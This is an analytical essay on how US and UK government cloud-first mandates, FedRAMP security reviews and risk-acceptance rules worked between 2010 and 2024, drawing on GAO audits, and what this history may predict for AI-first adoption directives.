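# What government cloud mandates predict about AI-first adoption directives

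## Background: adoption mandates, assurance and who accepts the risk

An adoption mandate is an order from central government that makes a technology the default choice for public bodies or sets dates by which they must use it. The United States issued one for cloud computing, called Cloud First, in December 2010. The United Kingdom followed in 2013, and its rule still bound central government in February 2025, according to *Government's Cloud First Policy is 12!* (2025), a post on the British government's technology blog. Since 2025 several governments have issued similar orders for artificial intelligence, known as AI-first directives. Officials often issued the cloud orders before anyone could check at scale whether the commercial services were safe, and the AI orders raise the same worry. The cloud orders are about fifteen years older, so their results may help predict how the AI orders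 will turn out.

Four issues in the cloud record bear on that prediction. Security practice is what agencies and vendors do to protect systems. Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs more than putting up with worse terms. Computer Weekly's *Cabinet Office updates decade-old public cloud-first mandate for central government* reported that, a decade after Britain's policy began, officials were concerned enough about lock-in to urge departments to buy from a wider range of providers. Sovereignty is a government's ability to keep its data and services under its own law, and its services running, whatever a foreign state or company decides. The official British guidance *Use cloud first* addresses part of this by referring buyers to rules on offshoring and data residency (the country where data sits), though data stored at home can still depend on a company abroad. Risk ownership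 concerns who decides to accept a risk and who answers for it if harm follows.

### Cloud computing and its three service models

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network instead of owning the machines. Figliola (2020), in *Cloud Computing*, a briefing for the US Congress, compares it to mains electricity. Customers draw what they need when they need it, pay for what they use, and share a common supply without knowing which power plant produced it. A public cloud is open to any paying customer. A community cloud uses the same technology but admits only a group with similar requirements, such as government agencies, and may cost more because fewer customers share it.

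The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, sorts cloud services into three models by how much of the system the vendor runs. With infrastructure as a service, a vendor such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure supplies basic computing capacity, and the customer installs the software it wants. With platform as a service, the vendor also runs the operating system and supplies programming tools, and the customer builds its own applications. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based email.

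Suppose an agency takes grant applications online. It could rent servers and run its own software on them, build the software on a vendor's platform, or subscribe to a finished grants product. The table shows who does which security work in each case, based on the National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024).

| Security task | Infrastructure | Platform | Software |
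|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the physical machines | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Updating the operating system | Agency | Vendor | Vendor |
| Setting the rules for network traffic | Agency | Both | Vendor |
| Fixing flaws in the grants application | Agency | Agency | Vendor |
| Managing settings, user accounts and applicants' data | Agency | Agency | Agency |

An agency that rents infrastructure must patch the operating system itself, while one that uses a platform or a finished product relies on the vendor to do it. Under all three models, the agency is responsible for its accounts, settings and data. If a manager leaves a former employee's account open and a thief uses it, the agency is at fault, and NSA points out that vendors are not responsible for detecting break-ins that follow from a customer's mistake. Customers often assume the vendor's duty to protect their data is broader than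 it is, and so neglect work that falls to them. The division of responsibilities also varies from product to product, most of all for software as a service, so the table is only a starting point.

Customers usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure that the vendor secures, and NSA advises them to look at assessments by independent evaluators. The more security work an agency hands to the vendor, the more it depends on other people's evidence that the work is done properly.

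### Who accepts the risk

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a US federal agency remains responsible for protecting its information when a contractor runs its systems. The act's main duties appear in the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, which requires the head of each agency to provide protection in proportion to the harm that a breach could do. The agency must test its security controls (the technical and procedural safeguards on a system) at least once a year, and an independent evaluator, normally the agency's inspector general, judges the whole security programme annually. After a major incident, the agency has seven days to notify committees of Congress.

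The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage technology, sets the working rules. Its *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), better known as Circular A-130, requires a senior official to sign an authorization to operate before any system goes into use. By signing, the official formally decides to run the system and to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, to individuals and to the nation. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, the chief information officer signs.

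NIST sets out the procedure in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The system's owner assembles a package of documents, and an authorizing official, who must be someone else, reads it and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The official may refuse. An official who agrees sets an end date for the authorization, can bring that date forward if concerns grow, and can attach conditions, such as limiting access to a small number of users.

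An agency can avoid much of this work when another agency has already authorized the same service. The second agency's official reviews the existing package and signs an authorization to use, and under NIST's guidance has the same level of responsibility as an official who signs after a full review. FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result, applies the same idea across government. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, agencies presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but each agency's own duty under the security law does not change.

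Formally, the authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk, and the agency head answers for it. This works only if the official has good enough evidence to judge the risk and can refuse without being penalized, and a statute can guarantee neither. A central mandate makes it harder to refuse, and it improves the evidence only if somebody also funds the testing. OMB's circular states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a citizen whose records leak cannot use it to sue. Pressure on the agency has to come from OMB, inspectors general or Congress.

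### Assurance and compliance paperwork

Assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the seller, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Compliance paperwork is the documents an agency or vendor produces to show that it followed the required steps. An authorization package contains both. The security plan describes controls that are, in NIST's phrase, "in place or planned", so it can include controls that do not exist yet. An assessor records in the assessment report whether the controls work as they should. The plan of action and milestones sets out how the owner will correct the weaknesses the assessor found.

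A security plan may state that every administrator must log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. That statement is paperwork. The agency has assurance on that point if an assessor tries to log in with a password alone, fails, and records the result. A package can contain every required document and still have very little testing behind it. *Cloud Computing* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a 2019 review of four major agencies that did not always summarize the results of control tests in their assessment reports. An official who signs off based on a report without that summary accepts a risk without knowing what the tests showed.

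Assurance also becomes outdated because cloud vendors change their services all the time. NSA warns that an update can weaken security despite the processes meant to prevent it. NIST's remedy is to make authorization continuous, with new assessment results whenever the controls change. This is demanding for the agency, which needs people to read those results for as long as it uses the service, not just at signing.

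### Three strengths of mandate

Mandates differ in how much they leave to the buyer. The mildest kind is an order to consider the technology first. *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (Kundra, 2011), written by the US government's chief information officer, described Cloud First as a requirement that agencies evaluate safe, secure cloud options before making any new investment. The British policy began in the same form. The 2013 announcement, *Government adopts 'Cloud First' policy for public sector IT*, required central departments to evaluate cloud products fully before anything else but left them free to choose something else. Departments used that freedom, and *Cloud First is here to stay* (2019), which drew on officials' interviews with public bodies, reported that the Food Standards Agency had moved entirely to the public cloud while the Ministry of Defence kept a mixture.

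A stronger order is to adopt the technology or justify not doing so. British policy has since moved to this position. Under the current *Government Cloud First policy*, public bodies should default to the public cloud and use other solutions only where that is not possible. Those that go elsewhere need evidence for the decision, including the business case and value for money. The earlier wording, which the trade publication Tech Monitor described as less direct, let buyers choose their department's own servers once they had properly considered cloud options. The burden of justification now falls on buyers who reject the cloud. The government's texts are still inconsistent, however, because *Use cloud first* requires buyers only to consider and evaluate cloud options before others.

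The strongest mandates set a deadline for adoption. Government Technology's *Vivek Kundra Unveils Federal IT Reform Plan* describes the plan that launched Cloud First in December 2010. It had 25 goals, due within six to 18 months, and required agencies to move at least one system to the cloud. If a proper security review takes longer than the deadline allows, the agency must either shorten the review or miss the deadline, a conflict that milder mandates can avoid.

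Cloud First was therefore both a duty to evaluate, in the strategy, and a deadline, in the plan. Years later, OMB's *From Cloud First to Cloud Smart* described the old policy as having granted agencies "broad authority" to adopt cloud services, which sounds more like permission than an order. Anyone who blames or credits Cloud First for something should say which of the three they mean, because a deadline might explain a rushed security review but permission to buy would not.

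### What one historical case can and cannot predict

Cloud First applied to agencies across the federal government, so there is no matching set of agencies without the mandate to compare them with. In *Shocking the System through IT Reform*, the White House credited the reform plan by contrasting the results with the period before it, when agencies were moving to the cloud only sporadically. That comparison doesn't separate the plan's effect from changes in the market over the same period. Kundra wrote that private companies, which had no mandate, were already using cloud services and benefiting from them. Some of the federal shift would probably have happened anyway, but the available figures are too poor to show how much. GAO reported in April 2019 that agencies' figures for cloud spending and savings were likely to be inaccurate.

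The cloud's security should also be compared with that of the alternative, which was usually a system that the government ran itself. Those systems failed too. In a breach of government-run systems that became public in 2015, hackers stole background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Older systems could also fail without an attacker. Kundra's example was the "Cash for Clunkers" scheme of payments for trading in old cars. The agency in charge expected 250,000 transactions over four months. Demand overwhelmed its system within three days of the first dealer registrations, and the system handled about 690,000 transactions within 90 days. Kundra chose the example to support his case for the cloud, but the general point holds. A breach at a cloud vendor counts against the mandate only to the extent that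 the agency's own system would have done better.

A single case can supply a mechanism, meaning a chain of causes that can be checked link by link. One candidate from the cloud record begins with a deadline that raises demand for a service. There are too few reviewers to test the service in time, and the agency's staff cannot look inside the vendor's system, so the authorizing official signs based on paperwork. This outcome depends on every link. With a looser deadline or enough reviewers, the official could wait for test results.

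The same chain of events seen with cloud mandates should occur with AI only where an AI-first directive sets firm deadlines, qualified testers are scarce and the agency cannot examine the model itself. Even then, the history of one technology cannot establish how likely that outcome is, or how often hasty approval leads to serious harm. But the prediction can be tested. If all three conditions hold and officials still get good test evidence before they sign, then either the proposed mechanism is wrong or something about AI prevents it from operating. If the conditions are missing, the cloud record is a poor guide to that directive.

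## 2010 to 2012: the US orders agencies to put cloud first

In 2010 the US government was spending about $80 billion a year on information technology. Kundra reported in the February 2011 strategy that many agencies used less than 30% of their server capacity, citing plans that agencies had sent OMB the previous August. Adding capacity to an existing service took months, and building a data centre for a new one took years. The number of federal data centres had grown from 432 in 1998 to 2,094 in 2010, according to Kundra (2010), in *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management*. Agencies also paid for duplicate systems, and the Department of Agriculture alone ran 21 e-mail systems.

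Kundra blamed the idle machines on uneven demand rather than bad management. An agency that owns its servers needs enough for its busiest period, so most of the time it uses only a fraction of them. If two agencies each need 30 servers in an ordinary month and 100 in their busiest, they must own 200 between them. If their busy months never coincide, a shared pool of 130 covers both, and the proportion in use in an ordinary month rises from 30% to 46%. Demand evens out further with hundreds of customers, and Kundra expected cloud services to use more than 60% to 70% of their capacity.

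### Three services in eighteen months

Jeffrey Zients, OMB's deputy director, announced a "cloud-first" policy at a technology industry event in Virginia in November 2010, as Datamation's *White House Pledges Cloud Computing Approach to Federal IT* reported. Kundra's plan of 9 December gave each agency's chief information officer three months to name three "must move" services. The agency had to move one of them to the cloud within 12 months of the plan and the other two within 18. Agencies did not always have to use a commercial vendor, because Kundra also provided for private government clouds and regional ones shared with state and local governments.

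In the February strategy, Kundra identified $20 billion of the $80 billion as a potential target for migration, based on estimates that agencies had given OMB. The press treated this as a forecast. Nextgov's *Cloud efforts to get 25 percent of IT spending* reported that about $20 billion would go to cloud projects, with the departments of Homeland Security and the Treasury expected to spend roughly $2.4 billion each. Kundra had estimated only how much could move, and he set no date.

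### Default to the cloud, or evaluate it

The two documents also worded the general rule differently. The December plan required agencies to "default to cloud-based solutions whenever a secure, reliable ...", while the February strategy required them to evaluate safe, secure cloud options before making any new investment.

An agency might need a new document system and find a cloud product that meets its security needs and costs about the same as a server in its own building. The plan's wording would require the agency to take the cloud product, while the strategy's wording would let it study the product, decide against it and buy the server. The plan's version lasted. GAO defined Cloud First as a default to the cloud, and so did the Congressional Research Service's *Overview and Issues for Implementation of the Federal Cloud Computing Initiative* (Figliola and Fischer, 2015).

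The plan made cloud the default only if the cloud option was secure, so a cautious official had some room to refuse. Kundra attached no such condition to the three services, so an agency that could find nothing secure enough still had to name three and move them on time. He wrote only that the new systems "should be compatible" with secure, certified platforms that private companies already offered.

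### Warnings that stayed advice

Kundra's strategy covered most of the risks that critics of cloud mandates later raised. He wrote that agencies should reduce the risk of vendor lock-in by making sure they could move their services to another provider and by holding competitive bids at regular intervals. Their contracts should let third parties assess the vendor's security controls and should include explicit service level agreements, which specify the performance a vendor promises and what the customer can do when the vendor falls short. Services with capable managers, technical experience and the ability to negotiate such agreements should move to the cloud early, and the rest should deal with their weaknesses first. He was even less firm about market power, writing that agencies "can consider" whether a small number of firms dominated the market and whether anyone had shown that a service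 could move from one provider to another.

An agency with time and skilled staff could follow this advice. The Department of Agriculture had already chosen a cloud e-mail service for its 120,000 users when the strategy came out. It compared the vendor's prices with those of the rest of the industry and wrote service levels into the contract, including a requirement to store the data within the country. Its staff and contractors checked 700 applications that relied on e-mail and found that only four needed new code. Kundra picked the case as a model, so the average agency probably did less well.

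The binding requirements were narrower than the warnings. Agencies had to name three services, write a project plan for each and move them by the deadlines. Kundra required each plan to cover milestones, risks, adoption targets, resources and the retirement of the old system, but not how to leave the new vendor. Agencies therefore still had only advice to consider lock-in, portability, staff readiness and market concentration, with no deadline and no document to submit. Of the subjects in the warnings, OMB later turned only security review into a rule with a deadline, a year after the order to migrate.

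Agencies also did poorly on the required paperwork. GAO's *Information Technology Reform* (2012), a July audit of seven agencies, examined 20 of the project plans and found 19 incomplete. Seven plans had no cost estimate and eleven had no performance goals. None of the plans for moving an existing service explained how the agency would retire the old one. Officials told the auditors that much of the information had not been available when they wrote the plans, as one would expect if agencies had to choose their services before working out what a move would cost.

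By then agencies were also reporting the problems that the unenforced warnings had described. A Treasury official told GAO that it was hard to leave a vendor, partly because the department could not see into the vendor's infrastructure and data. Homeland Security officials found it difficult to deliver cloud services without direct knowledge of the technology. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to teach staff an entirely new set of processes and tools.

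### The migration deadlines beside the security reviews

Agencies needed a way to know whether a cloud service was safe, and officials had recognized that they lacked one before the mandate existed. In May 2010 GAO found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, had begun buying cloud services on a larger scale without specific plans for a shared security assessment. NIST had not yet issued cloud-specific security guidance. FedRAMP was meant to supply the shared assessment. The table shows its progress alongside the migration orders.

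| Date | Order to migrate | Shared security review |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | OMB announces the cloud-first policy | Kundra publishes a draft of FedRAMP for comment |
| December 2010 | The 25-point plan sets the deadlines | The plan promises a government-wide review programme |
| Early 2011 | Agencies name their three services | Expected opening of FedRAMP, which does not happen |
| December 2011 | Each agency must have moved one service | OMB makes FedRAMP compulsory |
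| June 2012 | Each agency must have moved all three | FedRAMP opens to applications |
| December 2012 | Six months past the final deadline | FedRAMP grants its first authorization |

FedRAMP started at the same time as the mandate but fell behind it. In November 2010, Kundra, in *Proposed Security Assessment and Authorization for Cloud Computing*, called the draft an early step and asked for comments by 2 December. In January 2011, according to GSA's web page *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, officials expected the first phase to be running in the first quarter of that year, but it opened more than a year late.

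Steven VanRoekel, Kundra's successor as federal chief information officer, made FedRAMP compulsory. In *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, a memo dated 8 December, VanRoekel (2011) wrote that every agency "shall" use FedRAMP when it authorized a cloud service. The 12-month deadline for moving the first service was the next day. He gave the programme 180 days to open. It began taking applications on 6 June 2012, three days before the 18-month deadline, according to Nextgov's *FedRAMP takes applications for service providers* (2012). By then, GSA had accredited nine organizations to test cloud services for the whole government.

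When the programme opened, Federal News Network's *FedRAMP declares initial operating capability* reported that the first approved product was another six to 12 months away. The first approval came just under seven months later, on 27 December 2012, when GSA (2012) announced a provisional authorization for Autonomic Resources, a small North Carolina company that rented out computing infrastructure. A board of the chief information officers of GSA, Defense and Homeland Security granted it after a private assessor had audited the company's controls. Agencies could then reuse the evidence in their own decisions, which GSA estimated would save about $200,000 per authorization.

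Even without the delay, the timetable was very tight. If FedRAMP had opened at the end of March 2011 and taken the same 204 days to grant its first authorization, it would have done so in late October, seven weeks before the December deadline. One approved infrastructure company would also have been little use to an agency looking for an e-mail service. To give agencies a choice of reviewed services, OMB would have had to start the reviews well before the migration period began, or set later deadlines.

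To allow for the gap, VanRoekel gave agencies two years to bring services up to FedRAMP's requirements if they were already running or being bought when FedRAMP opened. The systems that agencies moved to satisfy the mandate therefore did not have to meet the common security standard until June 2014, two years after the last migration deadline.

Agencies still had to review the security of their own systems and authorize them under federal law, which could take a lot of work. When GSA moved its e-mail to Google, it had to certify more than 200 Google employees and the company's whole infrastructure, including hundreds of thousands of servers. GAO reported that this took more than a year. An agency that began a review that long on the day the plan came out would have missed the December 2011 deadline. Kundra had listed as a benefit of the cloud that it "eliminates long procurement and certification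 processes". That could become true once someone had certified a service and others could reuse the result, but the first agencies to move had to do the certifying.

Agencies did have some shared help. GSA had chosen 12 vendors for a government-wide infrastructure contract. Kundra's plan required GSA to open the contract to agencies after completing security certification, and GAO later counted that item as done. The matching e-mail contract was due by December 2011 but ran late after vendors protested. *Federal Information Technology*, VanRoekel's slides on the plan's first year, reported that GSA had reissued its request for quotes that November and expected to make an award in spring 2012. Guidance on writing cloud contracts appeared in February 2012, after the December deadline and four months before the June one.

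In October 2011 GAO testified that 22 of 24 major agencies were concerned or very concerned about the security risks of cloud computing. An HHS official told GAO that the plan had required agencies to move to the cloud before there was guidance on how to do it, and that some parts of the department were reluctant to move as a result.

There was a reasonable case for setting deadlines first. Kundra expected the early migrations to build skills inside government and push companies to develop suitable products faster. FedRAMP also needed vendors who wanted to be reviewed, and without a firm order, agencies might have waited for FedRAMP while vendors waited for customers. This argument supports ordering a few low-risk migrations early, but it gives weaker support for holding every agency to the same timetable however sensitive its data.

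### What moved first

By May 2011 agencies had named 78 systems. Of these, 14 were e-mail migrations and 10 involved websites and hosting, according to E-Commerce Times. For e-mail, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 417,000 inboxes, Agriculture 120,000, the Social Security Administration 108,000 and the Interior Department 85,000. By the end of the year the list had grown to 79 services, and VanRoekel reported that agencies had moved 40 of them and eliminated more than 50 old systems.

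Forty of 79 services is about half, while the plan had asked for only one in three by that point. The deadline does not explain all of this progress, because part of it came earlier. Four of the seven agencies that GAO audited already had cloud services running before the plan came out, and agencies could count work that was finished or under way. Eight of the 21 services in the audit were new, so they involved no migration. All seven agencies met the December 2011 deadline. Two expected to miss the June 2012 deadline for at least one service, and one of these, Agriculture, substituted a tool for handling freedom of information requests so that it would still have three. An agency can meet a target for the number of services moved by choosing whichever ones are ready.

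OMB and GAO also disagreed about how much the overall reform plan had achieved. In a separate report that April, GAO reviewed ten of the plan's 25 items. OMB counted seven of the ten as complete, but GAO counted only three and judged others, including the cloud item, partly done. OMB reasoned that an item had served its purpose once it led to further work.

Some of the first migrations were low-risk systems such as public websites, which agencies would probably have picked if they had chosen their pilots freely. The State Department, for example, moved a library catalogue and a site of historical documents. But most of the 21 services in GAO's listing carried more risk. Federal agencies grade each system as low, moderate or high by the harm a breach could do. Only five of the services were low, and thirteen were moderate, meaning a breach could cause serious harm. Fourteen of the 21 were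 to run on public clouds.

Two of those public-cloud services were graded high, meaning a breach could be catastrophic. One was the Small Business Administration's off-site backup of its records, and the other was a Treasury system for managing documents and freedom of information cases. FedRAMP's first set of security controls covered only low and moderate systems, so neither agency could have relied on the programme for these services, even if it had waited for it to open.

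## 2011 to 2024: how cloud security reviews worked and fell behind

OMB created FedRAMP so that one careful review of a cloud service could serve every agency. Before it opened, each agency certified its own systems. David McClure, a GSA official, told a House subcommittee in October 2011 that the quality of this work varied and that agencies had little trust in reusing one another's results. Agencies had reported spending $300 million a year on certifying all their systems, not just cloud services. According to *OMB Releases FedRAMP Policy Memo* (2011), the government's announcement of the programme, many agencies preferred to repeat a review even when another agency had already approved the same service.

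### One service's path through the review

Suppose a company wants to sell federal agencies a web-based product for handling grant applications. The first step is to set the product's impact level, which is low, moderate or high. Health, financial, emergency and law enforcement systems are typically high. A grants product that holds applicants' personal details would probably be moderate. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reported that 76% of the FedRAMP authorizations at 24 major agencies in April 2023 were for moderate services and 17% for high ones.

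The impact level determines the control baseline, the security controls a service must have. *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants agencies to adopt cloud services faster, counts 125 controls for low-impact systems and 325 for moderate-impact ones, including the same 125. Meeting the baseline can require rebuilding parts of the product. Two companies told GAO they had to change how their services encrypted data, and four said they had to maintain separate commercial and government versions of functions such as vulnerability management.

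The company then writes a security plan explaining how it has implemented each control. These plans often run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (2025).

The company hires a private firm, called a third-party assessor, to test the service. The assessor scans for known flaws, tries to break in, checks whether the controls work and writes up the results. The company then writes a plan of action and milestones for fixing the weaknesses. Assessors get their income from the companies they assess, which gives them some reason to be lenient, so the reliability of the review depends heavily on how closely the government reads the report.

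On the agency path, an agency that wants the product acts as its sponsor and does the initial review. The sponsor's staff go through the package, question the company and the assessor, and ask for fixes. The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to sign an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's programme office at GSA checks the assessment only after the official signs. It asks for any further corrections and lists the service on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public website where other agencies can find it. An agency can therefore use a service long before the central check is finished. ProPublica reported that several did so with Microsoft's GCC High, an office suite for sensitive unclassified data.

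Continuous monitoring begins once a service is listed. The company sends monthly updates that include its progress on known weaknesses, and an assessor retests the service every year. Under FedRAMP's guidance at the time of GAO's first audit, 97 core controls had to be retested at least annually.

### The central board and the reuse of approvals

A company could instead apply to the Joint Authorization Board, the panel from Defense, Homeland Security and GSA that granted FedRAMP's first authorization. The table compares the two routes as they stood in 2019.

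| | Agency path | Central board |
|---|---|---|
| How a company gets in | It finds an agency willing to sponsor it | It applies, and the board chooses mainly by federal demand |
| Readiness check before the full test | Optional | Required |
| Who reviews the evidence | The sponsor, then the programme office | Experts from all three departments |
| Result | The sponsor's authorization to operate | A provisional authorization |
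| Who reads the monthly reports | Each agency that uses the service | The board and the programme office, which report to agencies |
| Share of authorizations | About 75% | About 25% |

The board's approval was provisional because its members could not accept a risk on another agency's behalf. Cheriyan (2019), in *Statement of Anil Cheriyan*, told Congress for GSA that the same limit applies to an approval by a single agency. Another agency that reuses the approval starts with a finished package but still has to read it, implement the controls that fall to the customer, and sign its own approval letter. It should send a copy of the letter to the programme office, which can then warn it if the company has a breach or loses its authorization.

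Access restrictions made the package hard to read. GAO found that agencies got access for 30 days at a time, though they could renew it by e-mail. They also faced restrictions on downloading the files, and vendors' nondisclosure agreements limited what staff could share with colleagues.

By July 2019 agencies had reused each authorization about eight times on average. ITIF found that an average of nearly nine agencies relied on each board approval, while fewer than three reused each approval by a single agency. Some of the difference would exist even if agencies trusted both kinds of approval equally, because the board picked services with wide demand. But officials told GAO that the board's reviews seemed more detailed, and some agencies doubted other agencies' reviews or the assessors who had done the testing.

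The sponsoring agency did most of the government's work, and every later agency benefited. An agency could therefore save money by waiting for another to go first, and many seem to have done so. Eight agencies accounted for more than half of the initial agency approvals, although 70 were using FedRAMP services.

### Why reviews could not keep up

FedRAMP got faster, but agencies' demand grew faster still. The program took three years to authorize its first 40 products, then authorized about 40 in the 2018 fiscal year alone. Between 2015 and 2018, according to Cheriyan, the average time for a board authorization fell from more than 13 months to about 5.5, and for an agency authorization from about 15 months to eight. By July 2019 there were 143 authorized products and another 69 in the pipeline, more than a year and a half of work at the 2018 rate. In *Questions for Mr. Anil Cheriyan*, his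 written answers after the hearing, Cheriyan (2019) acknowledged that cloud adoption and growing cyber threats had "outpaced the capacity of the program".

That capacity was small. The programme office had seven employees in 2017, who attended more than 750 meetings that year. Its money came from a GSA fund that also paid for websites such as usa.gov. The board's reviewers often had other jobs, and there was enough money for them to review about 12 services a year. Much of the work was manual. A company might complete 33 Word and Excel files, and the company, assessor, board and agency then exchanged comments on them by e-mail.

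Sponsors were scarce too, so more money for the programme office would have solved only part of the problem. In GAO's 2024 study, officials at five of six agencies said they lacked the funds, staff or time to sponsor a service. Four vendors said they had trouble finding a sponsor, even among agencies that wanted to use their products. Vendors also caused some of the delay. Four agencies complained of companies that had incomplete documents or did not understand the process, and the Treasury's staff had to coach some of them through it.

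Vendors paid heavily for these reviews. At the July 2019 hearing *To the Cloud! The Cloudy Role of FedRAMP in IT Modernization* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2019), subcommittee chairman Gerry Connolly recalled that a review was supposed to take six months and cost perhaps a quarter of a million dollars, but said that in many cases it took years and cost millions. One witness came from Virtru, which sells tools for sharing data securely. Its authorization from the Federal Communications Commission took 20 months and cost $1.6 million. Companies with bad experiences are the most likely to testify, but ITIF's more general figures were also high, at six to 12 months for an agency authorization and sometimes more than $500,000.

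FedRAMP (2025) reported that by mid-2024 it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, averaging under 50 a year over the previous five. More than 75 services that agencies had already approved were waiting for its final review. At 50 a year, clearing that queue would take at least 18 months.

The queue shows that FedRAMP often made services wait when it was short of reviewers, rather than approving them too quickly. But an agency under pressure to use the cloud could use a service that was still in the queue or ignore the programme altogether.

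### GAO's 2019 audit: more use, and more ways around it

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) measured how often agencies did this. In 2018 GAO surveyed 24 major agencies, all of which replied, and 83 vendors, 47 of which replied. For case studies of HHS, GSA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), it also read the authorization documents for ten systems that ran on widely used FedRAMP services, looking closely at 24 of the 97 core controls. The ten systems were not a random sample, and GAO warned against generalizing from them.

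The 24 agencies' FedRAMP authorizations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. Each authorization is one agency's approval of one service, so a service approved by many agencies is counted many times. Approvals based on the board's work rose from 155 to 317, while those on the agency path rose from 235 to 609.

Yet 15 of the 24 agencies also used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized. One agency reported 90 of these services, and the other 14 reported 157 in total. In the same survey, agencies reported 590 authorizations through FedRAMP. If the two counts are comparable, about three in ten of the services they reported were unauthorized, four years after the June 2014 deadline for bringing all services into the programme. Among the 47 vendors, 31 also reported that agencies had used their unauthorized services in the 2017 fiscal year.

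A service outside FedRAMP could still have been reviewed. One agency had issued its own authorization because the vendor's FedRAMP review was taking so long. Officials at two agencies could not find an authorized vendor that met their unusual needs, and an official at another said that compliance cost vendors too much unless they expected enough federal customers. These explanations suggest that some agencies bypassed FedRAMP because its reviews were slow and it had too few authorized services. Stricter enforcement alone would have left those agencies without a service.

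OMB did not know how often agencies bypassed FedRAMP. VanRoekel had ordered every agency's chief information officer and chief financial officer to certify a list each April of the cloud services that could not meet FedRAMP's requirements, with reasons and proposed solutions. But GAO found that by 2019 OMB was collecting data only on services listed in the Marketplace, not on those outside the programme. When GAO recommended that OMB monitor agencies and hold them to account, an OMB lawyer replied that it had no mechanism for enforcing the policy. GAO answered that OMB could and should enforce its own policies. OMB's claim is hard to accept because it oversees agencies' spending, although cutting off an unauthorized service might also have stopped the work that depended on it.

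Even when agencies used FedRAMP, their paperwork was often incomplete in the ten case-study systems. All ten had a document dividing the security controls between the vendor and the agency, but only one had a security plan that fully described the controls GAO checked. Only three had assessment reports that summarized the tests of all the controls the agency was responsible for. The report for one system at GSA, which ran FedRAMP, lacked results for 17 controls. In five cases the agency had not prepared a letter authorizing the cloud service it was using.

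Some agencies thought GAO was judging documents rather than security. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of HHS, said the auditors had focused too narrowly on authorization papers. EPA said an accredited assessor had supplied full test results for one of its systems. GAO replied that nothing EPA provided summarized how the agency had tested its repair of a critical control. The agencies' objection was reasonable, since a missing summary does not prove that a control is broken, but it was weaker in EPA's case because the control had already failed once.

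Monitoring after approval was also weaker than officials had promised. McClure had told Congress in 2011 that vendors would report on key controls in near-real time, eventually through automated data feeds. In 2019, GAO found that the monitoring documents were copy-protected PDFs and Word and Excel files, which agencies could not easily load into their own security software. Staff had to open each file and check that it was the latest version. FedRAMP's repository could notify agencies of new files, but agencies did not know this. Of 23 agencies, 21 said the monitoring needed improvement.

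### The 2024 follow-up

In January 2024 GAO published a smaller study based on government-wide data and questionnaires sent to six agencies and 13 vendors, 11 of which replied. The 24 major agencies now held 1,478 FedRAMP authorizations, about 60% more than in July 2019. Growth had slowed from the earlier rise of 137% in two years.

Nine agencies, including GSA, reported to OMB that they were using unauthorized services in the last quarter of 2022, and 14 reported that they were not. The Defense Department's data were classified. Nine is fewer than the 15 in the earlier survey, but it is probably an undercount, because Veterans Affairs and the Treasury both told GAO that they had used unauthorized services and neither was among the nine. GAO also noted that OMB had not yet made sure that agencies' reports were complete and accurate.

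The study could not establish what a review cost because the estimates it collected covered different things. Eight vendors' estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, and five agencies estimated that sponsoring a service had cost them between $12,000 and $706,000. One vendor's $367,000 was only the assessor's fee, while another's $3 million included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. OMB had never specified what to count, so it could not tell whether its efforts to make reviews cheaper were working.

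The same gap casts doubt on the main claim about savings. In 2019 GSA estimated that agencies had avoided $285 million in costs by reusing authorizations 1,141 times, or about $250,000 each time. HHS later put its average cost of sponsoring a service at about $69,000 across 16 services, and the Small Business Administration estimated about $18,000 for each of two. An agency that reuses a package can hardly save more than a full review would have cost, unless GSA also counted tests that the agency would otherwise have paid for. Reuse surely saved money, but the total could be far from GSA's figure.

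### Better evidence about vendors, less progress inside agencies

Agencies were fairly positive about FedRAMP's effect on security. In GAO's 2018 survey, 11 said it had made their data more secure, 10 said it had kept them at the same level, and one said it had made them less secure because the agency had lost control over its data and insight into how they were protected. Two did not answer. These are the opinions of officials who had chosen or approved the services, and OMB complained that such surveys measure perceptions. The more specific answers are better evidence. Of 23 agencies, 22 found the independent assessments useful and 21 said that relying on the board's approvals reduced their costs.

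These answers are plausible because most agencies could not have produced such assessments alone. Before FedRAMP, agencies reviewed vendors separately and by their own standards. Under FedRAMP, a vendor had to meet a common list of controls and let an outside firm attack its service, and then repeat the process each year. ITIF pointed out that the controls could also protect a vendor's commercial customers, since companies often made the same improvements to both versions of a product. FedRAMP therefore changed security practice for the part of the system that the vendor ran, at least among vendors that went through it.

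The shortcomings in GAO's case studies were mostly in the part that agencies ran. An accredited assessor could test the vendor's servers, but the agency still had to set up its accounts, protect its data, test its own controls and read the vendor's reports. Most of the change in that work was in documents rather than practice. The list of outcomes for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* shows that by its last update, in March 2024, GAO had closed 20 of the 25 recommendations it made in 2019. Nearly all of those 20 were about fixing particular documents at the four agencies. The two that would have changed practice across government, on OMB's monitoring of agencies and the automation of vendors' reports, were still open.

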